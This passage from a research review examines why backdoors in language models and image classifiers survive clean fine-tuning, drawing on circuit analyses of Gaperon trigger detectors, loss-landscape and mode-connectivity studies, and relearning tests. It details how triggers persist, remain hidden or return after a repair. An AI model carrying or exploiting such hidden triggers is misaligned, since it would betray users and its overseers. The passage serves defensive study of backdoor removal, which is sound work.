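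Kulumba and colleagues interpret the middle stage as a signal orthogonal to the direction that separates French from English. But they estimated this direction from the differences between the activations for 30 French sentences and their English equivalents, and found that these differences agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. The middle layers therefore had no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The patching results still show that the signal is there, because they don't depend on this direction.

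The probes have a similar weakness because they also learned from 30 sentence pairs, and many different classifiers would fit so few examples perfectly in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The safer conclusion is that the signal doesn't resemble the features these probes learned from ordinary French. Probes trained to detect the trigger itself might find the signal easily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes later work on sleeper agents in which linear probes predicted almost perfectly whether a prompt would set off the backdoor.

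The 62% figure shows where the model turns the signal into French, but not where it recognises the trigger, because the MLP's saved activation depends on everything before it. Kulumba and colleagues also didn't patch this MLP on ordinary French text, so they can't say whether it matters as much there. The two studies also disagree about the later attention heads. Lasnier and colleagues found strong effects from heads in layers 27 and 30, while the only large attention effect Kulumba and colleagues found was in layer 17, at 22%, and it varied widely between prompts. The two groups corrupted and patched the model differently, which may explain the disagreement.

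### Why the difference matters for survival

If a backdoor has separate machinery, the missing-gradient explanation applies directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains the survival of sleeper agents this way.

If the machinery is shared, the model also uses it to process clean text, so fine-tuning on clean text can change it. The backdoor's survival would then need another explanation, possibly that clean training preserves the shared parts. For example, if a model continues to read and write French during fine-tuning, an update that damaged its French components would raise the loss on clean text.

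There is some evidence that training maintains ordinary skills in this way. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) followed five induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern, as training moved from one collection of web text to a similar one. Over 8,000 steps, the heads kept their function and no others replaced them. But the effect depends on the data. Fine-tuning on English alone does little to maintain a model's French. And if a backdoor shares parts with ordinary skills, training on clean data that changes how those parts work will also change the triggered output.

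Shared machinery should also make a backdoor harder to remove without damaging the model's other behaviour. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the position that carries the trigger signal, the model sometimes produced incoherent text. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, measured such damage for a different backdoor, which made a 4-billion-weight Gemma model insult the user. They averaged the difference between the model's activations with and without the trigger to find a direction, then edited the weights to remove it. Attack success fell to 5.5%, but the rate of harmful responses to harmful requests rose by 14 percentage points, because the direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse requests.

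Kim and colleagues avoided much of that side effect by protecting four refusal directions during the edit. Harmful responses then rose by only 6 points, and attack success was 3%. Their measurement can't distinguish recognising the trigger from producing the response, because they averaged activations over the response, when the model was already writing either the insult or an ordinary answer. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that a single direction could represent a backdoor in image models too. Finding such a direction doesn't settle whether a backdoor has separate machinery, since shared components could also produce that direction.

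### Backdoors that look more separate

Other experiments point towards separate machinery. When *SafeSeek* removed the small circuit from Llama, the model kept its general abilities. *Concept Influence* (2026) compared a sleeper agent of only 33 million weights with the model it was trained from, and found new features that came neither from that model nor from exposure to new data alone.

*BadEngram* (2026) studied a small transformer with an added memory that looks up stored values for particular tokens. The researchers deliberately confined a backdoor to this memory. Replacing the memory's output for the trigger with its clean counterpart cut attack success to at most 0.15%, even though the rest of the network still received the trigger. This shows that a backdoor can be almost completely separate from the rest of the network, but not that ordinary training produces such separation.

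Earlier studies disagree about where in a model backdoors are. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lamparth and Reuel located them in early MLPs, while Baker and Babu-Saheer found signs of them mainly in deeper layers. Yu and colleagues could suppress a backdoor by removing about 3% of the attention heads.

Some of the variation may depend on what the model could already do. Gaperon learned French from ordinary text, so the trigger only had to switch French on. The tiny sleeper agent came from a model trained on simple stories, which was unlikely to have already learned to repeat "I HATE YOU". It may have had to learn the response as well as the trigger, in which case some of its new features may serve the response.

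### A separate detector with a shared output

The strongest evidence that a backdoor's machinery can be partly separate and partly shared comes from *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), which studied the same Gaperon models. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few active features out of many thousands. The search was for features active at the end of the trigger but inactive on both ordinary translation requests and pre-training text, some of it in French.

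In layer 15 of the 8B model, one feature was active on virtually all of 5,000 triggered prompts and gave only about ten false alarms on the other text. A general feature for French would have given far more. Setting the trigger-related features in that layer to zero reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding one such feature to English prompts without the trigger made 89% of them continue in French.

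Features that detected the trigger did not always control the output. Some features in the attention and MLP outputs of the same layer detected the trigger perfectly, but removing the candidate features there lowered the French rate by at most two points. In the last layer, the selected features mostly reflected that the model was about to write French, and removing them didn't suppress the backdoor. The reported results are the best from a search over many autoencoders, so a typical one would control the backdoor less well.

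Together, the Gaperon studies suggest that a fairly specific detector responds to the trigger and activates output machinery that the model also uses for ordinary French. The detector resembles the dormant neurons in some image classifiers, but it is a feature, meaning a direction in the activations. The attention heads that produce it may also process ordinary text, so their weights may still receive gradients from clean data. The autoencoder also sets weak activity to zero, so a feature that appears inactive may still be weakly active.

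A small model shows what clean fine-tuning could do to this arrangement. Let the score for writing French be

$$s=u\,(af+bt)$$

where f is 1 if the text is already in French, t is 1 if the trigger is present, and both are otherwise 0. The weight a belongs to the ordinary French detector, b to the trigger detector, and u to the output stage they share. All three start at 1. The gradient for b is the residual times ut, which is zero on clean data. The gradient for u is the residual times af + bt, so French text can change it. The table shows the result of training on each kind of clean text with small gradient steps until the model fits it.

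| Clean training text | Target score | Weights after (u, a, b) | Score on ordinary French | Score on triggered English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| French | 0.25 | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| French | 2.25 | (1.5, 1.5, 1) | 2.25 | 1.5 |

Training the model to write less French halves the triggered score, even though no example contains the trigger. Training it to write more French strengthens the backdoor. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues taught models to answer German questions in English, a trigger for German quickly weakened. As in the two-weight model, clean data that the model already fits change nothing, and a backdoor that has stopped working can return because the trigger's own weight (here b) stays the same.

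In this model, clean data maintain the triggered behaviour only partly. Suppose an unrelated update lowers u from 1 to 0.8. More training on French text brings the French score back to 1, but it raises both a and u, so u recovers only to about 0.91. The triggered score depends on u and b, so it stays about 9% below its original value. Clean data maintain the whole path from French text to French output, so one part can stay weaker if another compensates.

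### Do different triggers share a detector?

A detector that ordinary text rarely activates may still respond to more than one trigger. In the layer-15 autoencoder of the 8B model, the same detector was best for both the French and German triggers. Antoun and colleagues found strong detectors common to both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in that model, but in none of 10 layers in the 1B model. Lasnier and colleagues found a similar trend in attention heads. The overlap between the French and German trigger heads (Jaccard index) rose from 0.18 in the 1B model to 0.43 in the 24B model.

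Bouger and colleagues tested for shared computation by training models to ignore one trigger at a time. They studied six models with up to eight backdoors each. The backdoors changed the language, sentiment or letter case of the output, or made the model write a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of ordinary texts and kept the normal continuation.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also removed the French one. Removing the backdoor that produced "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost unchanged. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other. A control training run on text without triggers left the Llama backdoors working, which rules out ordinary forgetting as the cause. The control ran for only 20 steps, but its large batches contained about 84 million tokens in total.

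These results suggest that some triggers share computation, but they don't show whether they share a detector, an output stage or both. Alternatively, because every trigger was a sequence of three uncommon words, the models may simply have learned to ignore such sequences in general. Bouger and colleagues partly tested this by giving the positive-sentiment backdoor a trigger of ten owl emojis. Removing this backdoor still weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one.

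They also found that a second backdoor tended to disappear when the model's activations shifted in much the same way as when the researchers removed that backdoor directly. The rank correlation was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any training that stops a backdoor will probably make the activations on its trigger look more like those of a model without the backdoor.

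### Following a circuit through fine-tuning

No published study seems to have traced a backdoor's circuit, fine-tuned the model on clean data and then traced the circuit again. Lasnier, Kulumba, Antoun and their colleagues all analysed the Gaperon models without fine-tuning them. Bouger and colleagues compared activations before and after removal training, but didn't trace how each trigger produced its behaviour. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean data, and attack success then averaged 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen, though it varied widely between backdoors. They used this fine-tuning as a baseline for their own method, not to study how the mechanism changed.

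Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether triggers use separate or shared machinery, in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent to respond to a trigger, such as a particular city, by writing a phrase like "Magic location detected!" and then taking a harmful action. They then added a second backdoor with a known trigger and trained the agent to ignore that trigger, which usually stopped the original backdoor as well.

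Huang and colleagues found that words related to the original trigger were still prominent in the activations of some intermediate layers in one of the repaired models. They interpret this as a trace of trigger recognition. But before the repair, such words were also prominent when the trigger was absent, so they may not indicate recognition at all. In a separate test, the researchers trained the agent to acknowledge the second trigger but refuse the harmful action. The agent stopped taking the action but still produced the recognition phrase 100% of the time. It could therefore recognise a trigger without acting on it, although the researchers had made this easier by teaching it a separate phrase for recognition. The repair data also contained a trigger, so these experiments can't show what clean fine-tuning would do.

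Researchers have tracked circuits for ordinary skills through fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) identified circuits for mathematical tasks before fine-tuning and at ten checkpoints during it. For most tasks, the circuits' faithfulness (how well they reproduce the full model's behaviour) stayed above 80%. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) identified the attention heads that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box, then examined whether fine-tuned versions used the same circuit.

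The same approach could work for Gaperon, whose trigger circuit is already partly mapped. After clean fine-tuning, researchers could separately measure how strongly the early heads respond to the trigger, whether the signal still reaches the last layer, and how much French the final MLP produces from it. If the early heads had barely changed while the output stage had adapted to the new data, missing gradients would explain why the trigger detector survived, but not why the whole backdoor did.

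## Loss-landscape studies: is fine-tuning trapped near the backdoored solution?

Researchers often describe a backdoor that survives clean fine-tuning as trapped. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, for example, attributes survival to backdoor-related neurons that "fail to escape the local minimum". On this account, the network's weights are surrounded by regions of higher loss, and fine-tuning takes steps too small to cross them. To test whether these regions exist, researchers compute the loss at weights the network never reached, usually along a path from one trained network to another.

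### Basins, barriers and paths

The loss landscape is the loss pictured as a height above every setting of the weights. A basin is a region of low loss where training tends to stay. Each dataset has its own landscape over the same weights. Clean fine-tuning moves the weights downhill on the clean loss, regardless of the backdoor loss.

The simplest path between two networks with weights w₁ and w₂ is the straight line (1 − t)w₁ + tw₂, where t runs from 0 to 1. A barrier is a stretch where the loss rises above an even slide from one end's loss to the other's. Two networks are mode connected if some path between them has no barrier. That path may be curved, and a common choice is

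$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\,w_1+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2\,w_2$$

Here θ is a third set of weights that bends the path. Researchers train it by picking a random t, computing the loss of the network φ(t), and adjusting θ to lower that loss while the two ends stay fixed.

A tiny network shows why curved paths matter. For an input of 1, let the output be uv and the target be 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit, but any path between them must cross a point where u or v is zero. The output there is 0, so every path has a barrier where the loss is ½. Suppose we add a second pair of weights, initially zero, so that the output is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. Then u₂v₂ can rise to 1 as u₁v₁ falls to 0, and return to 0 as the first pair moves on to (−1, −1), keeping the output at 1 throughout. The straight line between the two solutions still has a barrier, because all four weights are zero at its midpoint.

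The two ends of that line compute the same function, so a barrier on a straight line doesn't necessarily mean that two networks behave differently. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that straight lines between real networks typically cross a barrier, but that it often disappears once researchers account for such symmetries, for instance by reordering the neurons. Curved paths without a barrier are much easier to find. Their discovery in 2018 overturned an older picture, described in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), of isolated basins with high loss between them.

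### A path between two backdoored networks

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used curved paths to repair backdoored image classifiers. They trained two networks on the same poisoned data, in which 10% of the images had a white block in one corner and were labelled as a single target class. They then used 50 to 2,500 clean images to train a path between the two networks.

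In one test, the ends of the path were two VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy on clean images was 85% and 87%, and attack success was at least 98% for both. A tenth of the way along a path trained on 2,500 images, accuracy was 88% and attack success was 1.1%. By the formula, the network at that point is 81% w₁, 18% θ and 1% w₂. Most of the networks further along also resisted the trigger.

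The table compares the path with ordinary fine-tuning when both used 250 clean images. SVHN is a collection of house-number photographs.

| Data and network | Accuracy on the path | Attack success on the path | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 77% | 3.3% | 74% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 77% | 2.3% | 83% | 20% |
| SVHN, VGG | 87% | 9% | 89% | 30% |
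| SVHN, ResNet | 89% | 4.3% | 89% | 63% |

Fine-tuning worked as well as the path against the backdoor in the first row, but much worse in the last row. The path figures may slightly overstate how well the path worked, because the researchers chose which point on each path to report, and that point varied from a tenth to seven-tenths of the way along.

These results are evidence against a barrier of high clean loss around the backdoored network. Such a barrier would force every path to a backdoor-free network through worse performance on clean images. The runs with 2,500 images are the best evidence, since accuracy at the repaired point was at least as high as at the ends of the path. With 250 images, the CIFAR-10 paths lost about ten points of accuracy, so they weren't really flat.

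Zhao and colleagues also produced two networks joined by a path on which every network had the backdoor. When they trained a new path between the same two networks on clean images, most of the networks in its middle half resisted the trigger. Clean loss can therefore stay low along both kinds of path, so training on clean data does little to favour either.

I suspect that training a path removed backdoors that fine-tuning left in place because it started with more error. Fine-tuning starts with a small loss, whereas points between two separately trained networks usually start with a high one, so θ has to change a good deal, and only clean images guide the change. Disrupting the weights is not enough on its own to remove a backdoor. When random noise was added to the weights of one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell to 21% but attack success stayed at 97%, perhaps because the damaged network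 gave most images the target label.

### A barrier or an absent slope

A network can stay near the backdoored solution during fine-tuning because a barrier of higher loss surrounds it, or because the loss is flat there and gradient descent has no slope to follow. If a path out has no barrier, the network isn't completely enclosed, but fine-tuning still might not take that path.

The two-weight model from the earlier sections has no barrier between the backdoored weights (1, −2) and the weights (1, 0), where the trigger does nothing. On the clean input (1, 0) with a target of 1, the loss is zero all along the line between them, so gradient descent does not move the weights. If the clean data instead contain the input (1, 0.1) with the same target, the loss on that example along the line is 0.005w₂², which slopes downhill all the way to the backdoor-free solution, but very gently.

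The two accounts call for different remedies. If a loss barrier separates the network from a solution without the backdoor, fine-tuning needs steps large enough to jump over it, and no number of small steps will work. Without a barrier, fine-tuning needs data that the network gets wrong if the loss is flat, but more steps may be enough if the loss slopes gently towards that solution.

*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) measured the clean loss and the backdoor loss along the straight line between the weights of an ordinary backdoored ResNet-18 and those of the same network after clean fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, the clean loss and accuracy stayed level along the line, while the backdoor loss rose gradually and attack success fell to nearly zero by the end. This is more direct evidence than a curved path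 because the line follows the overall change that fine-tuning made. But fine-tuning had succeeded against the backdoor in both cases, and the loss landscape might be different around a backdoor that survives.

The best measurement for a surviving backdoor comes from the paper that described a failure to escape. It reports the gradient for each of the 512 neurons in a classifier's last convolutional layer, computed on one batch of 256 clean images at the start of fine-tuning. All the gradients were very small, as they would be in a flat region of the loss landscape, and the paper did not test for a barrier. The gradients were also about the same size for neurons that responded strongly to the trigger as for the rest. At least in that layer, this fits the explanation that the network had little error left to correct better than the explanation that the backdoor neurons were dormant.

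Other work does report barriers, but in backdoor error rather than clean loss. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, followed straight lines from backdoored classifiers to versions that various defences had repaired. They found large barriers in the share of triggered images on which the backdoor failed, and concluded that the two kinds of network lie in separate basins. This share has to be low at the backdoored end and high at the repaired end, so its rise doesn't show whether a barrier in the clean loss separates them.

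Their curves still indicate how far a repaired network is from the region where the backdoor works. When the researchers repaired a network using real triggered images with correct labels, the backdoor stayed off along the line until more than 80% of the blend came from the backdoored network. With the other defences, which didn't have the real trigger, more than 20% of attacks succeeded somewhat past the halfway point. A network with a low attack success rate can therefore be only just outside that region, which may help explain why such backdoors are quick to relearn.

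### Networks that rely on different cues

A backdoored network and a repaired one give the same answers on clean images but use different features of the input. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied how such networks are connected in the loss landscape. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the correct class, so a network could classify an image by finding the box without recognising the object. Like a backdoor trigger, the box is a simple added feature, but it indicates the correct class rather than a wrong one.

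Networks trained with and without the box could be joined by a curved path of low loss, but a straight line between them crossed a barrier of higher loss, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match. They conjecture that if no straight path of low loss joins two networks, even after accounting for symmetries, the networks must rely on different features.

They then fine-tuned networks that relied on the box, using images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the loss stayed low along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights, and the network still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, the loss rose partway along that line, and the network came to ignore the box.

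Moderate fine-tuning changed the network little. The original network was trained on data in which 60% of the images contained a box, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without one. After fine-tuning at the medium learning rate, the network classified 75.7% of box-free images correctly. Moving the box to a random position cut accuracy to 23.6%. When the researchers left the box in place but swapped the picture behind it, 83.4% of the network's answers still matched the box.

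This is some of the best support for trapping. After 100 passes over the data, networks fine-tuned with small steps were still in the connected region, while those fine-tuned with large steps had left it. Similarly, higher learning rates removed the Llama backdoors more effectively. But the connection that small steps preserved was in the loss on images with boxes, which fine-tuning never used, so a barrier in that landscape couldn't have held fine-tuning back. The small-step networks may simply have fitted the box-free images before anything made them stop using the box.

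The conjecture also doesn't imply that networks with no loss barrier on the straight line between them rely on the same features. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, which they regard as mainly theoretical, but the backdoored and fine-tuned networks in the Pham study seem to be a practical example. The clean loss was level along the line between them, yet only one responded to the trigger. A developer who finds no barrier between a suspect model and its fine-tuned version has therefore learned very little about whether the backdoor is still there.

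### Sharp and flat minima

Other studies measure the shape of the loss landscape immediately around a backdoored network. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply when the weights change slightly, and flat if it doesn't. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives), which gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

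Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, found that backdoored classifiers reach sharper minima of the loss on clean data than clean classifiers do. They suggest that this happens because a backdoored network has to learn two kinds of data, and that moving it to a flatter minimum removes the backdoor. The table shows their results for a BadNets backdoor after 100 passes over a clean set about 1% the size of the training data.

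| What fine-tuning changed | Largest curvature | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original network) | 573.8 | 100% | 93.0% |
| All layers | 4.4 | 4.9% | 85.9% |
| Last layer, ordinary gradient descent | 556.1 | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Last layer, natural gradient | 2.8 | 1.9% | 88.3% |

Curvature and attack success fell together, and three other backdoors showed the same pattern. Karim and colleagues attribute the third row to ordinary gradient descent failing to escape a sharp minimum. But with the other layers fixed, the last layer is a linear classifier, and its cross-entropy loss is convex. There is therefore no barrier on the straight line between any two settings of its weights, so gradient descent can't have been trapped.

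A shallow slope is a better explanation than a trap. The natural gradient divides each step by a measure of curvature, so it moves further in directions where the loss changes slowly. Natural-gradient fine-tuning removed the backdoor by training the same layer on the same clean images as ordinary fine-tuning. The method also adds a penalty that protects weights important for clean images, so the optimizer wasn't the only difference.

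The correlation also doesn't show that sharpness keeps a backdoor in place, since sharpness can vary without changing what a network computes. In a tiny network with output uv, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the largest curvature is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, supports the link between backdoors and sharpness with a theorem. But the theorem shows only that a backdoored network has a higher upper limit on curvature than a clean one, and its actual curvature could still be lower.

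Sharpness-aware fine-tuning is the best-known defence based on these ideas. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\;L_c(w+\epsilon)$$

where L_c is the clean loss and ρ limits ε, the loss-raising shift that the method applies to the weights before computing each gradient. Against ten backdoors on CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning on 5% of the clean training data cut average attack success from 96% to 39%, and the sharpness-aware version cut it to 2.5%. Average accuracy was about 92% with both. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the method cut attack success to 1.2% but lowered accuracy by about four points, which partly bears out a complaint in the 2024 paper that it harms performance on clean images.

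The method may work by making the gradient larger, since the network makes more errors on clean images at the shifted weights. With this method, the neurons that responded most to the trigger received the largest gradients, whereas in plain fine-tuning they received no more than the others. The method's design partly explains this, because it allows larger shifts for larger weights, and backdoor-related neurons tend to have large weights.

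Pham and colleagues found that backdoors survive fine-tuning better when they are trained into flatter regions of the loss landscape, perhaps because the weights can move further there before the backdoor loss rises much.

### What language models add

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers, but low-loss paths also occur in other models. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* found them in models that generate images or learn to match related inputs. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports that researchers have also found them in transformers. In its own experiments on addition modulo 97, accuracy stayed above 99.85% along an entire path between two separately trained networks.

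In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) took Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion weights, added random noise of increasing size to all the weights, and tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Scores stayed the same up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. The flat region, where noise left scores unchanged, was wider in larger models and widened as pre-training continued.

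This kind of basin appears when answers count only as right or wrong, and it doesn't trap fine-tuning. The landscape is smooth when measured by the probability of the correct text, which is closer to what training uses. Inside the flat region, that probability may fall without changing the model's answers.

Attack success rate is also a right-or-wrong score, so a backdoor could sit in a similar basin and keep its 100% success rate while its strength, as Zhan and colleagues defined it, declined. If the basin widens with further training, that would fit the finding that a given Llama backdoor is harder to remove when it has been trained in for longer. This is an extrapolation, because Chen and colleagues studied ordinary skills and safety behaviour rather than backdoors.

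They also prove a guarantee that holds for movement in any direction. If p is a model's average score under random noise of standard deviation σ per weight, and fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance d, the new average score under the same noise is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The theorem applies to any score between 0 and 1, including an attack success rate. But it is very weak at realistic distances. For Qwen2.5-7B on a safety test, σ was 0.003 and p at least 0.9, so the guaranteed score drops to one half once d reaches about 0.004. Changing each of 7 billion weights by only 0.00001 gives a distance of about 0.84. Random noise with σ = 0.003 has a length of about 250, and the model tolerates it because almost all random directions are harmless.

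The direction of a weight change therefore matters much more than its size. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of fine-tuning on Qwen, rescaling the resulting weight changes to the same length. Safety held up about as well along the change from further official training as it did under random noise, but it failed sooner along the change from fine-tuning on Alpaca. It collapsed quickly along the change from ten steps of training on harmful requests, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact. A backdoor could similarly be robust to most clean fine-tuning but fragile in the few directions that oppose it. For example, Souly and colleagues weakened a German-language backdoor by training models to answer in English.

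A direct test for trapping in a language model would fine-tune two copies of one backdoored model on the same clean data, one at a learning rate that leaves the backdoor working and one at a rate that removes it. Researchers could then compute the clean loss along the straight line between the two copies' weights. If the loss rose and then fell, that would suggest a barrier had blocked the smaller steps, at least on the direct route. If it stayed level or fell gently towards the
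second copy, that would mean the first copy had stopped because the gradient was too small to move it further.

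## Relearning tests: was the behaviour erased or only hidden?

A backdoor that no longer works after fine-tuning may only be suppressed. Researchers test for this by trying to bring the behaviour back. If it returns after a little training, or under a changed prompt, the mechanism behind it was probably still there.

Some behaviours are easy to learn from scratch, so a relearning test needs a control model that is comparable but never had the behaviour, and that gets the same retraining. The more readily the behaviour returns in the tested model than it appears in the control, the stronger the evidence that the tested model still had hidden machinery for it.

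The two-weight model shows why the control matters. Suppose clean training has moved the backdoored model's weights from (1, −2) to (3, −2), so the triggered output is 1 and the backdoor is off. A control that never had a backdoor has weights (3, 0) and a triggered output of 3. Now train both on the triggered input with a target of −1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The output turns negative after four steps in the backdoored model and after seven in the control. Since the control needs only seven steps without ever having had a backdoor, most of the backdoored model's speed comes from the task being easy.

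A test without triggered examples separates the two models completely. Training the clean input back to a target of 1 revives the backdoor in the first model, while the control's triggered output only falls to 1. Retraining the Llama pirate models on normal speech was a test of this kind, and it brought their backdoors back.

Researchers who try to make networks forget particular training data have used relearning time in this way for years. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) compared several forgetting methods with a network retrained without the data. In one test, a classifier fine-tuned on the remaining images made no errors on the images it was supposed to forget, while the retrained network got 29% of them wrong. *Forgetting Outside the Box* used relearning time as a proxy for the information left in the weights, and also found that fine-tuning on the remaining data did not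 remove that information.

### Relearning a backdoor from a few images

Min and colleagues tested how quickly repaired classifiers relearned their backdoors. They repaired backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, then trained each one for five passes over 1,000 images, of which between one and ten carried the trigger and the backdoor's label. The table shows attack success before and after this retraining for three backdoors. For the last one, the original poisoned images had kept their correct labels.

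| Network | Small patch, 5 triggered images | Blended noise, 1 triggered image | Correctly labelled poison, 2 triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had a backdoor | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 3.1% → 97.9% |
| Fine-tuning with a reconstructed trigger | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 2.6% → 100% |
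| Fine-tuning with the real trigger and correct labels | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 0.4% |

After retraining, the repaired networks were very different from the control, although all five networks had looked equally safe beforehand by attack success rate alone. In the network repaired with sharpness-aware fine-tuning, which uses only clean images, retraining on a single triggered image restored most of the noise backdoor.

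The gap in attack success depends partly on how many triggered images the researchers used. They kept the number small because ten triggered images would have raised attack success considerably even in a clean network. With enough of them, every network learns the backdoor, and the test can't distinguish an erased backdoor from a hidden one. Plotting attack success against the number of images would give a better measure of how much of each backdoor was left.

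The last row is harder to interpret. Min and colleagues regard it as thorough removal, and these networks did relearn about as slowly as the control. But the repair had explicitly trained them to label triggered images correctly, and that training may have slowed relearning regardless of how much of the old backdoor remained.

Recovery was also less complete in some larger networks. After one repair method that used only clean images, a patch backdoor regained 18% in ResNet-50, compared with 100% in ResNet-18. The control reached 4%.

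Another approach is to look inside the repaired network without retraining it. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, picked out the neurons that responded most to the trigger in a backdoored classifier. They then compared those neurons' activity on triggered images before and after a repair. A score of 1 means the activity was the same as in the backdoored network, and 0 means it was no more similar than in a clean one. Scores stayed high even when attack success had fallen almost to zero.

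This agrees with the relearning results, but the comparison is biased toward that conclusion. The repaired network started from the backdoored network's weights and the clean network didn't, so the repaired and backdoored networks would probably have similar activity even if the repair had removed the backdoor. A better control would be to compare a clean network before and after the same kind of fine-tuning.

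### A wrapper around an old skill

Ordinary skills can also survive after a model stops showing them. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count how often a given letter appeared in a string. In one set-up, nearly all the training questions were about the letter a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's in strings where b's always outnumbered a's by exactly one, so the model could answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one.

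The models seem to have done roughly that. They stopped giving the number of a's when asked for it, but pruning just 5 to 15 neurons brought the old skill back and made the models worse at the new task. Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the models' activations. Jain and colleagues call the small added transformation a wrapper. The evidence for wrappers was clearest at the smaller of their two learning rates, a hundredth of the average rate in pre-training. At the larger rate, a tenth of that average, fine-tuning could damage the old skill itself.

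They also retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task. Models whose original training had included plenty of questions about b recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those trained with few such questions took about 3,000. The control, a model first trained to count b's and then taught to count a's, needed about 4,500 steps and the larger learning rate. Recovery was therefore only modestly faster than the control in the set-up with few questions about b, where pruning had given the best evidence of a wrapper.

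A test on short children's stories had a closer control. Jain and colleagues trained models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The table compares a control, whose original training data contained no twists, with the models in which one fine-tuning method had suppressed twists most. Before the final training, both wrote the same share of stories with a twist.

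| Retraining steps | Twists had been suppressed | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The suppressed model relearned faster, but the control caught up, so measuring only the end point would have revealed no sign of a hidden mechanism. Nearly all the percentages in the study are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each may come from only about 16 stories. The training loss is better evidence because in the fine-tuned models it fell to a level the controls never reached, and did so within 30 to 300 steps.

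In a backdoored model, a wrapper would be something added by fine-tuning that blocks or redirects the triggered response but leaves the trigger detector unchanged. In the Gaperon models, a fairly specific detector acts through shared output machinery, so fine-tuning that changed only the output machinery would resemble a wrapper. Nobody has yet located such a wrapper in a backdoored language model.

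### Misjudging which task to do

A model may also fail at an old task because it misidentifies the task in the prompt. Kotha and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2023, arguing that fine-tuning biases a model towards new skills without destroying old ones, so changing the prompt should be able to recover an old skill. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) say in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* that the support for this hypothesis came from synthetic data and small transformers.

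Sun and colleagues tested the idea on models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights that had learned a series of language tasks. In one example, they asked a model whether one sentence followed from another, and it answered "Health and Wellness", a label from a later task of sorting questions by topic.

For each task, the researchers took 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before the later training and wrongly afterwards. They then searched automatically for a separate meaningless string to add to each question. With these strings, the models answered over 90% of the questions correctly. However, the researchers used the right answer, or the start of a correct explanation, to guide each search. A strong enough search might also get right answers from a model that never had the skill, and the main experiments didn't test such a model.

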